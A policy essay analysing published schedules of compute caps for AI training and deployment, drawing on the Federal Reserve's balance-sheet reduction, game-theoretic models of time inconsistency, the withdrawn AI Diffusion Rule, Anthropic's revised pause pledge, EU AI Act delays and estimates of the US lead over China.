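This is roughly what one would expect if investors react to a plan when it is published rather than when it is carried out. It isn't proof, because the study does not compare scheduled reductions with similar unscheduled ones. It also tests the dates on which holdings fell, and a cap rose on few of those dates. In Kitco's *QT not quite "paint drying," but having little impact so far* (2024), Fed governor Christopher Waller offered another reason for the mild reaction. Central banks usually buy bonds in a crisis and shrink their holdings in calmer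 times, so the reaction may have been mild because markets were already calm.

Short event windows can also miss a slow reaction. On the day of Bernanke's testimony in 2013, the 10-year yield rose only 9 basis points, hardly more than for the average announcement in this study. Most of the rise came over the following weeks. Because the Fed released its plans gradually, much of their effect may also have come before the official announcements, as Luzzetti acknowledged in MNI's *Active QT Can Aid Hikes Without Market Turmoil*.

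The finding most relevant to the Fed's purpose is less favorable. Du and colleagues attribute part of the rise in yields to changes in what investors expected interest rates to be three to six months later, even when the announcement was no surprise. Investors apparently still treated news about bonds as news about rates. Du and colleagues caution that central bankers often spoke about interest rates on the same day, which could account for some of this. Casalena rejects the explanation entirely because the Fed had made clear that its bond reduction was not a signal about rates. But that shows only what the Fed wanted investors to think, and one of the studies he reviews, by Lloyd and Ostry, finds that investors did revise their expectations. He objects that the study lumps together different kinds of announcements.

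Casalena's own estimates, which use weekly data from 2013 to 2025, suggest that American announcements generally had little effect. The exceptions were the 2013 turmoil and some messages about the timing of the second programme, though these results weaken when he looks only at the half-hour around each announcement. He finds a much larger effect from the reduction itself. He associates each $1 trillion of reduction that drains money from the banking system with a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the 10-year yield over the medium term. In practice, other changes in the Fed's accounts offset much of this. If he is right, a schedule can make a step less surprising without reducing the effect of the step itself.

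### How far the comparison holds for AI

The Fed's experience supports publishing a schedule for routine steps, at least when the audience is well prepared and conditions are calm. It is less reassuring about periods of stress, when refusing to depart from the schedule can itself become news. The committee also decided during each programme when to end it, so neither programme shows that an institution will keep to a painful schedule until the end.

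A cap on AI would be harder to keep than the Fed's caps. The Fed was limiting itself and had no wish to exceed the limit, whereas a regulator would be limiting companies that want to train larger models. A competitor can also overtake an AI developer that holds back, but no rival central bank stood to gain when the Fed did so. Finally, the Fed could respond to bad news by changing interest rates, without changing its caps. A regulator whose only instrument was a compute cap would have to either ignore an accident or break its schedule.

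The Fed's compliance with its caps was also easy to check. It publishes its balance sheet every week (Federal Reserve, 2022), so anyone could compare the reduction in its holdings with the cap in dollars. AI developers publish no comparable weekly account of their training compute, and a regulator would first have to decide which operations to count.

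## What is capped, and how the steps are calculated

Anyone who writes a schedule of caps for AI has to choose a quantity to limit and work out how far each step must move the cap to produce the intended pace. The Federal Reserve set its caps in dollars, and a billion dollars of bonds meant much the same thing in 2019 as in 2017. A FLOP is a less stable unit because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. A cap that stays at 10^27 FLOP therefore permits a more capable model every year.

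### The published proposals

Several published plans contain a schedule for training compute or could include one. No government is known to have adopted any of them.

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, posted online around January 2025, gives the fullest calendar. Its plan would put all frontier developers on the same annual cycle. Developers first register their plans with a regulator, including how they expect the model to behave and what would make them halt the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run. It evaluates all models that arrive by 30 June as if they had arrived together, and those that pass may go on sale on 31 December. Alignment researchers then have a year to study them. If no model passes, the regulator delays the next increase until one does. Models two or three generations behind the frontier need no oversight. The plan doesn't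 specify a starting level or the size of the annual increase, and it leaves open whether the regulator may adjust the thresholds with notice.

A set of rules that circulated online in 2023 would set two thresholds and raise both slightly every calendar day, rather than once a year, on a published schedule. The rules don't include the size of the daily increase. Inspectors would have to watch any training run above the lower threshold, and nobody could train above the upper one without special permission. If someone discovered a way to train more efficiently, an international board of experts could quickly vote to lower the thresholds.

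In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any output of a model and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which an AI system runs. Both are "adjustable as appropriate", with no set dates. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, an international agency could lower the limit on total compute to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if that were safe. The compute total includes more than the final training run. For instance, if a small model learned from the outputs of a large one, the compute used to train the large one also counts.

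The strictest proposals are treaties. A draft from 2023 would prohibit AI systems whose development took more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Its member countries would review the limits at least once a year, and a new agency would eventually adjust them. The draft's expectation that dangerous AI will need less compute over time implies that the limits will fall, but it has no formula for lowering them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also bans training above 10^24 FLOP. It adds monitoring of training runs that use at least 10^22 FLOP, an amount 16 Nvidia H100 chips could perform in about a week. The treaty's technical body would learn from these medium-sized runs how fast algorithms were improving and could adjust the thresholds.

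| Proposal | What it limits | Starting level | Direction and steps | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* | Size of a training run | Not given | Up once a year, by an unstated amount | Undecided, possibly the regulator |
| Daily-increase rules (2023) | All computation behind a run | Not given | Up slightly every day, down after discoveries | A board of experts, for cuts |
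| Keep the Future Human | Compute behind an output, and running speed | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | Up or down, no dates | An international agency with its member countries |
| Draft treaty (2023) | Compute used to develop a system | 10^24 FLOP | Probably down, after yearly reviews | Member countries, later an agency |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | Either way, as evidence comes in | The treaty's technical body |

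The starting levels differ by a factor of a thousand because the plans have different aims. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so it would have stopped frontier training immediately. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would let training runs grow for a while. If the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 and compute grows fourfold a year, developers will reach that limit in summer 2027.

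None of these plans would let a developer look up the limit for January 2029. The two with steps at regular intervals don't specify the size of the steps, and the three with a starting limit don't include dates for changing it. To complete a schedule, a regulator would need to decide how fast it wants AI to advance and estimate how fast algorithms are improving.

### The arithmetic of effective compute

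Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If developers learn to reach the same level of capability with a third of the operations, 10^27 FLOP will do what 3 × 10^27 did before. As long as someone trains at the cap, effective compute at the frontier follows a simple rule:

growth in effective compute = growth in the cap × growth in efficiency

If a regulator wants effective compute to grow fourfold a year, it divides four by the yearly growth in efficiency and multiplies the previous cap by the result. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the cap may rise to 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 times its previous level, but if efficiency improves sixfold, the cap must fall to 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 times. The table starts from a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and shows the limits that would keep effective compute growing fourfold a year.

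| Yearly gain in efficiency | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^26 | 8.9 × 10^26 |
| 4x | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 6x | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 60x | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^24 |

All four rows are within the range of published estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites studies that estimate the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. Two regulators with the same goal could therefore publish schedules that move in opposite directions if they relied on different studies.

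A regulator that misjudges efficiency gains will miss its target by a widening margin. If it assumes threefold annual gains and the true figure is sixfold, the cap rises 1.33x a year and effective compute grows eightfold a year. After two years the frontier has advanced 64-fold instead of the intended 16-fold. If it assumes sixfold gains and the true figure is threefold, the frontier advances only fourfold over the same period. Developers probably know more than anyone else about their own efficiency gains, and they would have an interest in persuading the regulator that the gains are small.

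Even with threefold annual efficiency gains, a fourfold target would be well below the current pace. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, frontier laboratories may be able to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year. Combined with those efficiency gains, this would make effective compute grow fifteenfold a year. A cap that doubled every year would allow sixfold growth. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the same cap would allow twelvefold growth, though effective compute would grow even faster without a cap.

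A falling cap eventually becomes very hard to enforce. At sixfold efficiency gains, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would take about 28 years to fall to 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips can perform in a week. At sixtyfold gains, it would take little more than four years. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls.

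The formula also leaves out improvements made after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a model can become riskier without any more training compute if it reasons step by step or produces several answers and picks the best. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, can give a developer similar capabilities for much less compute. A regulator could include these gains in its efficiency estimate, but that would make the estimate even easier to dispute.

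### Formulas that avoid the efficiency estimate

Alternatively, the limit could be relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would suit a reporting threshold because it keeps the regulator's workload manageable. A cap would also need a time limit. If the only rule were that nobody may exceed twice the largest run to date, three record runs in one year could raise the cap eightfold.

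AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The limit moves forward automatically as models age, and nobody has to estimate efficiency. The rule lengthens the delay between generations but doesn't fix how fast AI improves, because a nine-month-old model is also more capable when progress is quick. The group's own modelling suggests that this rule would slow progress less than its proposals for dividing up companies' compute at low levels of capability, and more at high levels, where the group thinks slowing down matters most.

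A company could also limit capability growth directly. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a laboratory work out how fast it can safely advance with its current procedures and commit to going no faster, unless keeping that commitment would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Such a limit targets what people worry about more closely than a FLOP cap does, and it could come with a published timetable. But it would require an agreed way to measure overall capability, which is harder than counting FLOP.

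### Would a cap slow algorithmic progress too?

Researchers need compute to test new methods. If a cap slowed their work, efficiency would improve less, and the regulator could allow a higher limit. The arithmetic so far leaves out this effect.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how many past innovations researchers could still have made under compute caps of different sizes. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments had taken and to record the combined speed of the chips.

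A FLOP cap limits the total number of operations that a researcher or company may perform in a given period, such as 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips they may own and use. A researcher under a hardware cap can still perform a large number of operations by running a few chips for a long time, while one under a FLOP cap can use thousands of chips if the experiment is short.

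The two caps therefore block different inventions. The experiments behind ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s but used a negligible number of operations, so a strict hardware cap would have stopped them but a FLOP cap would not have. A quarter of the innovations required a negligible number of operations. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, would have been well within either cap. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

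A FLOP cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. A hardware cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These caps are far stricter than any in the schedules above. They limit everything a researcher does, whereas a cap on the size of a training run lets developers run any number of smaller experiments. Among innovations that needed a non-negligible amount of compute, the amount needed has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of what a cap of 10^27 would allow for a single run. A regulator who sets a schedule at that level should expect efficiency to keep improving at close to its normal rate.

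The study has gaps that could shift the result either way. Published papers rarely mention failed experiments, and a new method often needs much larger tests before a company trusts it, so the real compute requirements were higher than the estimates. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and look for cheaper methods. The catalogue leaves out innovations that companies have kept secret and everything that happens after pretraining. It also counts every innovation equally, so it doesn't show whether the caps would have blocked most of the efficiency gains or only a small share.

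Some proposals, including the 2025 treaty draft, would therefore restrict research as well. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some of these restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He thinks they would be hard to verify, and much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Large steps and small steps

Two schedules with the same average growth can lead developers to behave very differently. A cap that doubles every year can jump on 1 January or rise by 0.19% a day. Suppose each run is limited by the cap on the day it starts. A developer that is ready to train on 1 December could then double the size of its run by waiting a month if the cap rises annually, but increase it by only 6% if the cap rises daily. The annual step therefore discourages large runs late in the year and causes a rush in January.

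*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* expects this rush and proposes using it. If every developer trains a model of the new size at about the same time, researchers can study that generation before anyone starts the next. Because the regulator sets a single approval date for all models submitted by the end of June, a company that finishes in January gains no head start in the market. However, the evaluators' workload would be uneven, since they would alternate between designing tests and applying them. Developers that rent chips would also all want them in the same months.

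Daily increases avoid the rush but leave no natural point at which to stop and evaluate. They might be easier to defend politically, because delaying one day's increase by a month makes almost no difference. Delaying an annual doubling by a month would leave every developer with half the limit it had planned for that month, which gives companies and their critics a reason to fight over the date. Quarterly steps of 19% would be a compromise, since no developer could gain more than 19% by waiting for the next step.

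Steps of any size lead developers to bunch at the cap. Three companies that would otherwise have trained with 1.2, 2 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP will all stop just below a cap of 10^27 FLOP, where a small measurement error can determine whether one of them has broken it. They can no longer outdo each other by training larger models, so they will put more effort into better algorithms. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* lists this as a possible problem, because a sudden algorithmic leap could make progress less smooth than increases in compute would.

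Companies can also keep buying chips while a cap limits what they may train. This produces a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that they can apply all at once when the limit ends. The size of the overhang depends on the gap between the growth of the cap and the growth of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI's computing equipment has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much performance as the year before. Together these figures suggest that computing capacity grows almost threefold a year. If it exactly triples, it will be 27 times larger after three years. The cap will have grown by less:

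| Yearly change in the cap | Cap after three years | Possible jump if the cap ends |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 8 times the original | 3.4x |
| Rises 1.33x | 2.4 times the original | 11x |
| Falls to 0.67x | 0.3 times the original | 91x |

The last column shows how much larger a run could be on the day the cap ended, if the developer used the same share of its chips for the same length of time as at the start. A schedule whose caps have to fall because algorithms are improving quickly would therefore also do the most damage if it collapsed. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* claims to avoid overhangs because each pause ends with a new maximum. The new maximum prevents an unlimited jump at the next step, but the overhang still grows if the steps are smaller than the growth in chips or the regulator keeps postponing them.

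The most detailed argument about overhang concerns *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China stop improving AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would speed up an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about fivefold. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would run 25 times (5 × 5) faster than it would have without the agreement, so one that might have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040, it would run around 600 times faster.

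These figures are speculative, and two objections seem fair. A participant in the online discussion of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that compute isn't the only input to progress. More chips will not speed up an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, doubts that speed is the main source of danger. Researchers would also have learned more about alignment during the pause, which might make a faster explosion safer than a slower one that started earlier. The first objection is strongest against the 600-fold estimate, but even at 25-fold, a regulator would have much less time to react.

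Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments freeze the construction of chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. That would remove most of the overhang. It would also be easier to reverse, since allowing more construction later is easier than destroying expensive buildings. The disadvantage is that software leaks more easily to secret projects. Forethought also thinks that larger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller models whose reasoning people cannot follow. The choice matters less for a domestic cap lasting only a year or two, because companies have less time to accumulate unused chips.

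### Limits on deployment

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* deliberately places few restrictions on the use of a model after approval, though its author asks whether approval should also cover how a company runs the model. A deployment cap would need its own schedule, and regulators would first have to choose a unit for measuring deployment.

The number of users is the easiest measure to understand but the least informative, because one person may ask a few questions a week while another directs thousands of AI agents. A limit on users would also miss a company's internal use of its models, including for AI research. The number of copies running at once is closer to the fear of a coordinated swarm, but a company can divide the same work among many slow copies or a few fast ones. Inference compute covers both internal and external use and can be added up across data centres.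 As with training compute, efficiency gains let a company do more with a fixed amount, so a regulator would need a similar correction for each step.

The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s in Keep the Future Human restricts how fast an individual AI system may run. About 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed would reach it. The limit applies to the compute behind one series of outputs, so a company could probably serve more customers by running more separate copies. The cap would therefore restrain a very large connected system more than it would restrain ordinary growth in use.

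Other proposals limit the total. *AI 2040* caps annual growth in the production of robots and computing hardware at fourfold, and countries issue tradable permits. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes an American limit for 2032 of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. The fourfold cap is the nearest thing to a published growth rule for deployment, although it limits equipment, not how companies use it. The reviewer expects the robot limits to be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate. Limits proportional to population would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country had at the start.

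*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in permits for the compute companies use to deploy AI. The market is meant to cut emissions and help academics and smaller companies, who could profit from running models efficiently. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests auctioning compute permits weighted by risk, so that developers have a financial reason to make their systems safer. A permit market allocates compute under a cap, but someone still has to set the size of the cap each year, and a goal for emissions may not lead to the same cap as a goal for safety.

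Deployment is also harder to police than training if someone steals or publishes a model's weights. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A deployment cap can work while the model stays in a few large data centres, but after a theft or release, inspectors would have to look for very small clusters.

Finally, a deployment cap can conflict with another popular idea for slowing AI development. AI Futures Project wants companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers, which leaves less for building stronger models. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. This floor requires it to use at least 70 for customers and a deployment cap limits it to 80, so it can obey both. A year later it has 300 units and the cap has doubled to 160, but the floor now requires 210. Together, the two rules now cap the hardware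 it can use at about 229 units, so it must switch off or sell the other 71, assuming that idle chips don't count towards the floor.

The floor and the cap conflict because the floor treats serving outside customers as a safe use of spare compute, while the cap treats widespread use as dangerous in itself. A regulator could reconcile them by capping only the newest models and letting companies meet the floor with older ones. The schedule would then have to specify when a model no longer counts as new.

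## Why a promised cap is abandoned when it falls due

A regulator could choose a sensible unit, estimate efficiency gains correctly and publish well-judged steps, and still abandon the schedule the first time a step hurt someone. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A promise that was best to make, even a sincere one, is no longer best to keep when it falls due, often because other people have acted on it in the meantime.

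Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, its best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build. Patents pose the same problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage them, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. In both cases, a well-meaning government that picks the best policy each day ends up worse off than one that cannot change its mind.

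### A cap that one developer promises another

The payoffs below are invented. They measure what each outcome is worth to a leading AI developer, after allowing for the risk of an accident. In January 2027 the leader promises to keep its 2028 training run below 10^27 FLOP. Its rival must then decide how much hardware to order for 2028 and cannot easily change the order later.

| What the leader does in 2028 | Rival ordered for a small run | Rival ordered for a large run |
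|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the limit | 60 | 20 |
| Exceeds the limit | 75 | 40 |

In 2027 the promise is worth making, because if the rival believes it and holds back, the leader can expect 60 instead of the 40 from an open race. But by January 2028 the rival has placed its order. If the rival believed the promise, the leader can get 75 by exceeding the limit. If it didn't, the leader still does better by exceeding the limit, getting 40 instead of 20. The rival can work this out a year earlier, so it orders for a large run, and the leader gets 40. The same table applies to a government that caps its own developers while another country watches.

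*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Robert Barro and David Gordon, 1983) shows how reputation can lead a policymaker to keep a promise it is tempted to break. The central bank in the model is tempted to create more inflation than people expect, because the surprise briefly raises employment. If it does, people expect high inflation next time and the bank loses the benefit of being believed. It therefore keeps its promise when the future value of being believed exceeds the one-time gain from breaking it.

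In the AI example, the leader gains 15 by exceeding the limit (75 − 60). If the rival then disbelieves the next promise, the leader gets 40 at the next step instead of 60, a loss of 20. The leader may give the next step less weight than the present one because it is impatient, doubts that the next step will ever arrive, or expects someone else to be in charge by then. If that weight is *w*, the leader keeps its promise when

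20 × *w* > 15

so *w* must be above 0.75.

Barro and Gordon also found that a central bank's most ambitious promise may not be believable. In the simplest version of their model, the public's distrust after a broken promise lasts one period. The lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is then (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + *q*) times the rate it would choose with no reputation to protect, where *q* is the weight it gives to the next period. That is about 5% of the no-reputation rate when *q* is 0.9 and a third of it when *q* is 0.5, so people would not believe a promise of zero inflation. If caps work similarly, a developer under heavy pressure might keep a mild limit but break a strict one, so a regulator could get more restraint from the looser schedule.

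### The last step

Reputation cannot protect the last step of a schedule, because no later step remains at which to punish the developer. Suppose the leader has promised limits for 2028 and 2029 only. In 2029 it will exceed the limit to gain 15. The rival expects this and places orders for a large run in 2029 whatever the leader did in 2028. The leader will therefore get 40 in 2029 even if it kept its 2028 promise, so it has no reason to keep that promise and breaks both.

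People are rarely this calculating. The rival may suspect that the leader's executives would keep their word even at a loss, and that gives less scrupulous executives a reason to keep theirs for a while. Developers would then probably keep the early steps and break the late ones. A schedule with no announced end would also help, since nobody could identify the last step in advance.

Even if a schedule has no last step, AI development may have one. *AI slow down* (Kumari 2026) recounts President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins". An official who believes that the first country to reach some level of capability will gain a lasting advantage will see the step just below that level as the last one that matters. Breaking the cap at that step might gain the country 200 instead of 15, and there would be little opportunity for anyone to punish it later. This reasoning comes from the model,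 and nobody has tested it on AI. The official's belief can wreck a schedule even if the belief is mistaken.

Many supporters of caps want them because they think AI could soon become overwhelmingly powerful, but the same belief makes the final step most tempting to break. Their best reply is that someone who expects to lose control of such a system gains nothing by building it first. In the table, that fear would push the 75 below 60, and the leader would keep its promise out of self-interest. A schedule is in most danger when leaders expect a large advantage from building the system first and don't expect to lose control of it.

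### The American caps that were to rise until 2027

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office, is the closest a government has come to a published schedule of staged caps on AI, although it limited chips abroad rather than training runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states the limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of the chips' combined speed.

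A country's basic cap was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 chips, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. A December 2024 draft raised the cap from 507 million TPP in 2025 to 1.02 billion by 2027, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025), but officials replaced these steps with a single figure before publication.

The rising caps applied to companies that passed a security review. Each company could install the following amounts in each country, and several could operate in the same country without using up that country's basic cap. The chip numbers are based on an estimate, quoted by Transformer, of 15,832 TPP per H100.

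| Period | Cap per company and country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| July–September 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| October–December 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
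| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Officials had forecast how large the leading training clusters would become and set each cap about 12 months behind the forecast. They called the result a "three-year roadmap" that would give the industry predictability, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). They published no figures beyond 2027 because they expected security needs and the industry to change, and planned to review the later limits every year.

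For companies based in allied countries, the rule used percentages instead of steps. Those that passed the review could place up to 25% of their computing power outside the allied group, and up to 7% in any one country outside it. The amount allowed grows with the company, so the limits can be set without a forecast.

Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025. The Japan Times reported that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told reporters the unusually long 120-day comment period would give the incoming administration time to settle in and change the rule. The officials who published the schedule therefore knew that they could not bind the administration that would have to carry it out.

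On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told staff not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025): the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

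Kydland and Prescott's model only partly explains this case, because the people who broke the promise had not made it. Trump's officials had no reputation at stake in keeping Biden's word and had openly opposed his AI policies. They also had to please allies who objected to the caps. Nvidia and Oracle had warned that the caps would push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, a claim that Transformer considered weak because Chinese companies could barely make enough advanced chips for their own market. European Union officials had also feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

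The withdrawal did little visible harm to the administration, which issued guidance the same day on Huawei's chips and on keeping American chips out of Chinese hands, and promised a replacement rule. The change was probably harder on exporters. The old text stayed in the federal regulations until the formal repeal 18 months later. CustomsMobile's copy, last checked for updates in August 2026, still included instructions for applying for chips under a country's TPP cap. Companies that wanted a three-year roadmap had limits that no official would enforce but that a future official might revive.

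### Anthropic's pledge and Europe's dates

Anthropic fits the theory better, since it made the pledge to pause and then dropped it itself in February 2026. Its revised policy no longer requires it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This condition also explains the change, because a developer that stops while others continue may give up its place at the frontier without making anyone safer, the outcome worth 20 in the table.

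When Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, it could hope that competitors would copy it or that governments would make it compulsory. The pledge also required little of Anthropic at the time, because the dangerous capabilities it covered were still some way off. By 2026 those capabilities were much closer, and no American law required a competitor to stop. Anthropic may have been sincere in both 2023 and 2026.

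Anthropic's business did not visibly suffer, and it went public nine months later. The harm to its credibility is harder to measure. When Amodei now writes that Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence in building AI safely, readers can point to an earlier pledge to stop that the company dropped. That may be one reason he calls the company's voluntary measures experiments and asks Congress to bind everyone. However, Anthropic did pause some training in the summer of 2026, even without the old pledge.

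The European Union postponed deadlines it had written into law. Under the original AI Act, the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, would have applied from 2 August 2026. Duties for AI built into already regulated products would have followed a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and the European Parliament and the member governments agreed. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

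These are duties rather than caps, but their dates worked like the scheduled steps of a cap. Legislators took about eight months to pass the delay, so changing the schedule took them far more effort than it took Kessler to write an instruction to his staff. The delay also penalised companies that had prepared on time. A company that hired compliance staff for August 2026 gained no advantage over one that waited, and both have learned to wait next time. The EU did keep some of the Act's earlier dates, including the bans on certain uses in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August.

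No one openly broke a limit in force in any of these cases. The Commerce Department withdrew the Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, and the EU's delay took effect six days before the first high-risk duties were due. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic's old pledge had never forced the company to stop. A schedule's critics should therefore watch for revisions in the months before a step falls due, when the burden is close enough for people to complain but no one has yet violated anything. We cannot tell from three failures how often schedules fail, because kept promises attract less attention.

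### How many steps a country can keep alone

A country that slows its own developers uses up its lead over other countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's view that the lead over "authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's, limits how far democracies can slow down. The size of that lead therefore affects how many steps in a schedule of caps the United States could keep to on its own.

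Most recent estimates of the American lead over China in AI are close together. AI Futures Project puts the lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives six to seven months, though its author suspects the true gap is about two months wider because American companies hold back their best models for longer before release. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* gives around six.

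The illustrative schedule at the start doubles the cap each year. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute can then grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold. If capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, the frontier would advance at about 72% of its old pace (log 6 ÷ log 12), and the country would lose 3.3 months of its lead each year to a rival that continued at full speed. The table also covers a stricter schedule, which limits growth in effective compute to fourfold a year, and a complete halt.

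| Policy | Lead lost per year | A 4-month lead lasts | A 6.5-month lead lasts | An 8-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs double yearly | 3.3 months | 14 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| Effective compute grows fourfold yearly | 5.3 months | 9 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| Complete halt | 12 months | 4 months | 6.5 months | 8 months |

With annual steps, the country could complete one or two years of the mild schedule, or at most one year of the strict schedule, before its rival caught up. This assumes the country would give up its entire lead, which no government would accept. The shrinking lead also worsens the last-step problem, because the government would face its most consequential step when its lead was smallest.

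AI Futures Project, which supports pacing, thinks domestic limits could gain "at most a year or so" if China did not regulate too, and that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. If the American government published a ten-year schedule alone, it would therefore be promising steps that even supporters of pacing expect it to drop.

### Why the follower may slow down too

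The table assumes that China would keep its old pace, which is probably too pessimistic. Chinese developers distil American models and use methods that American researchers have already proved. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can also wait a few months to buy specialised datasets and training environments that American companies paid a premium for. Theft and loose talk among researchers also help them.

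According to the same analysis, China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way. Much of that figure comes from the Institute for Progress, which estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Past trends suggest that this advantage alone should be worth about 13 months. Using the little evidence available, such as experiments by DeepSeek, the institute calculates that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months.

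The 13 to 14 months are an estimate of the gap's size, which differs from the time China would need to close it. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. Covering four to eight months of progress in that year would mean China was moving at a third to two-thirds of the usual speed. A partial US slowdown would presumably reduce China's speed by less. But if China fell to 85% of its old pace under the mild schedule, a lead of 6.5 months would last about four years instead of two.

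If 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three months. By this rough estimate, American developers that gave up half of their computing power would lose only about three months of their lead. Tighter export controls would also have a limited effect. Remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint, which cites the same institute. Losing both would set Chinese developers back by slightly less than three months.

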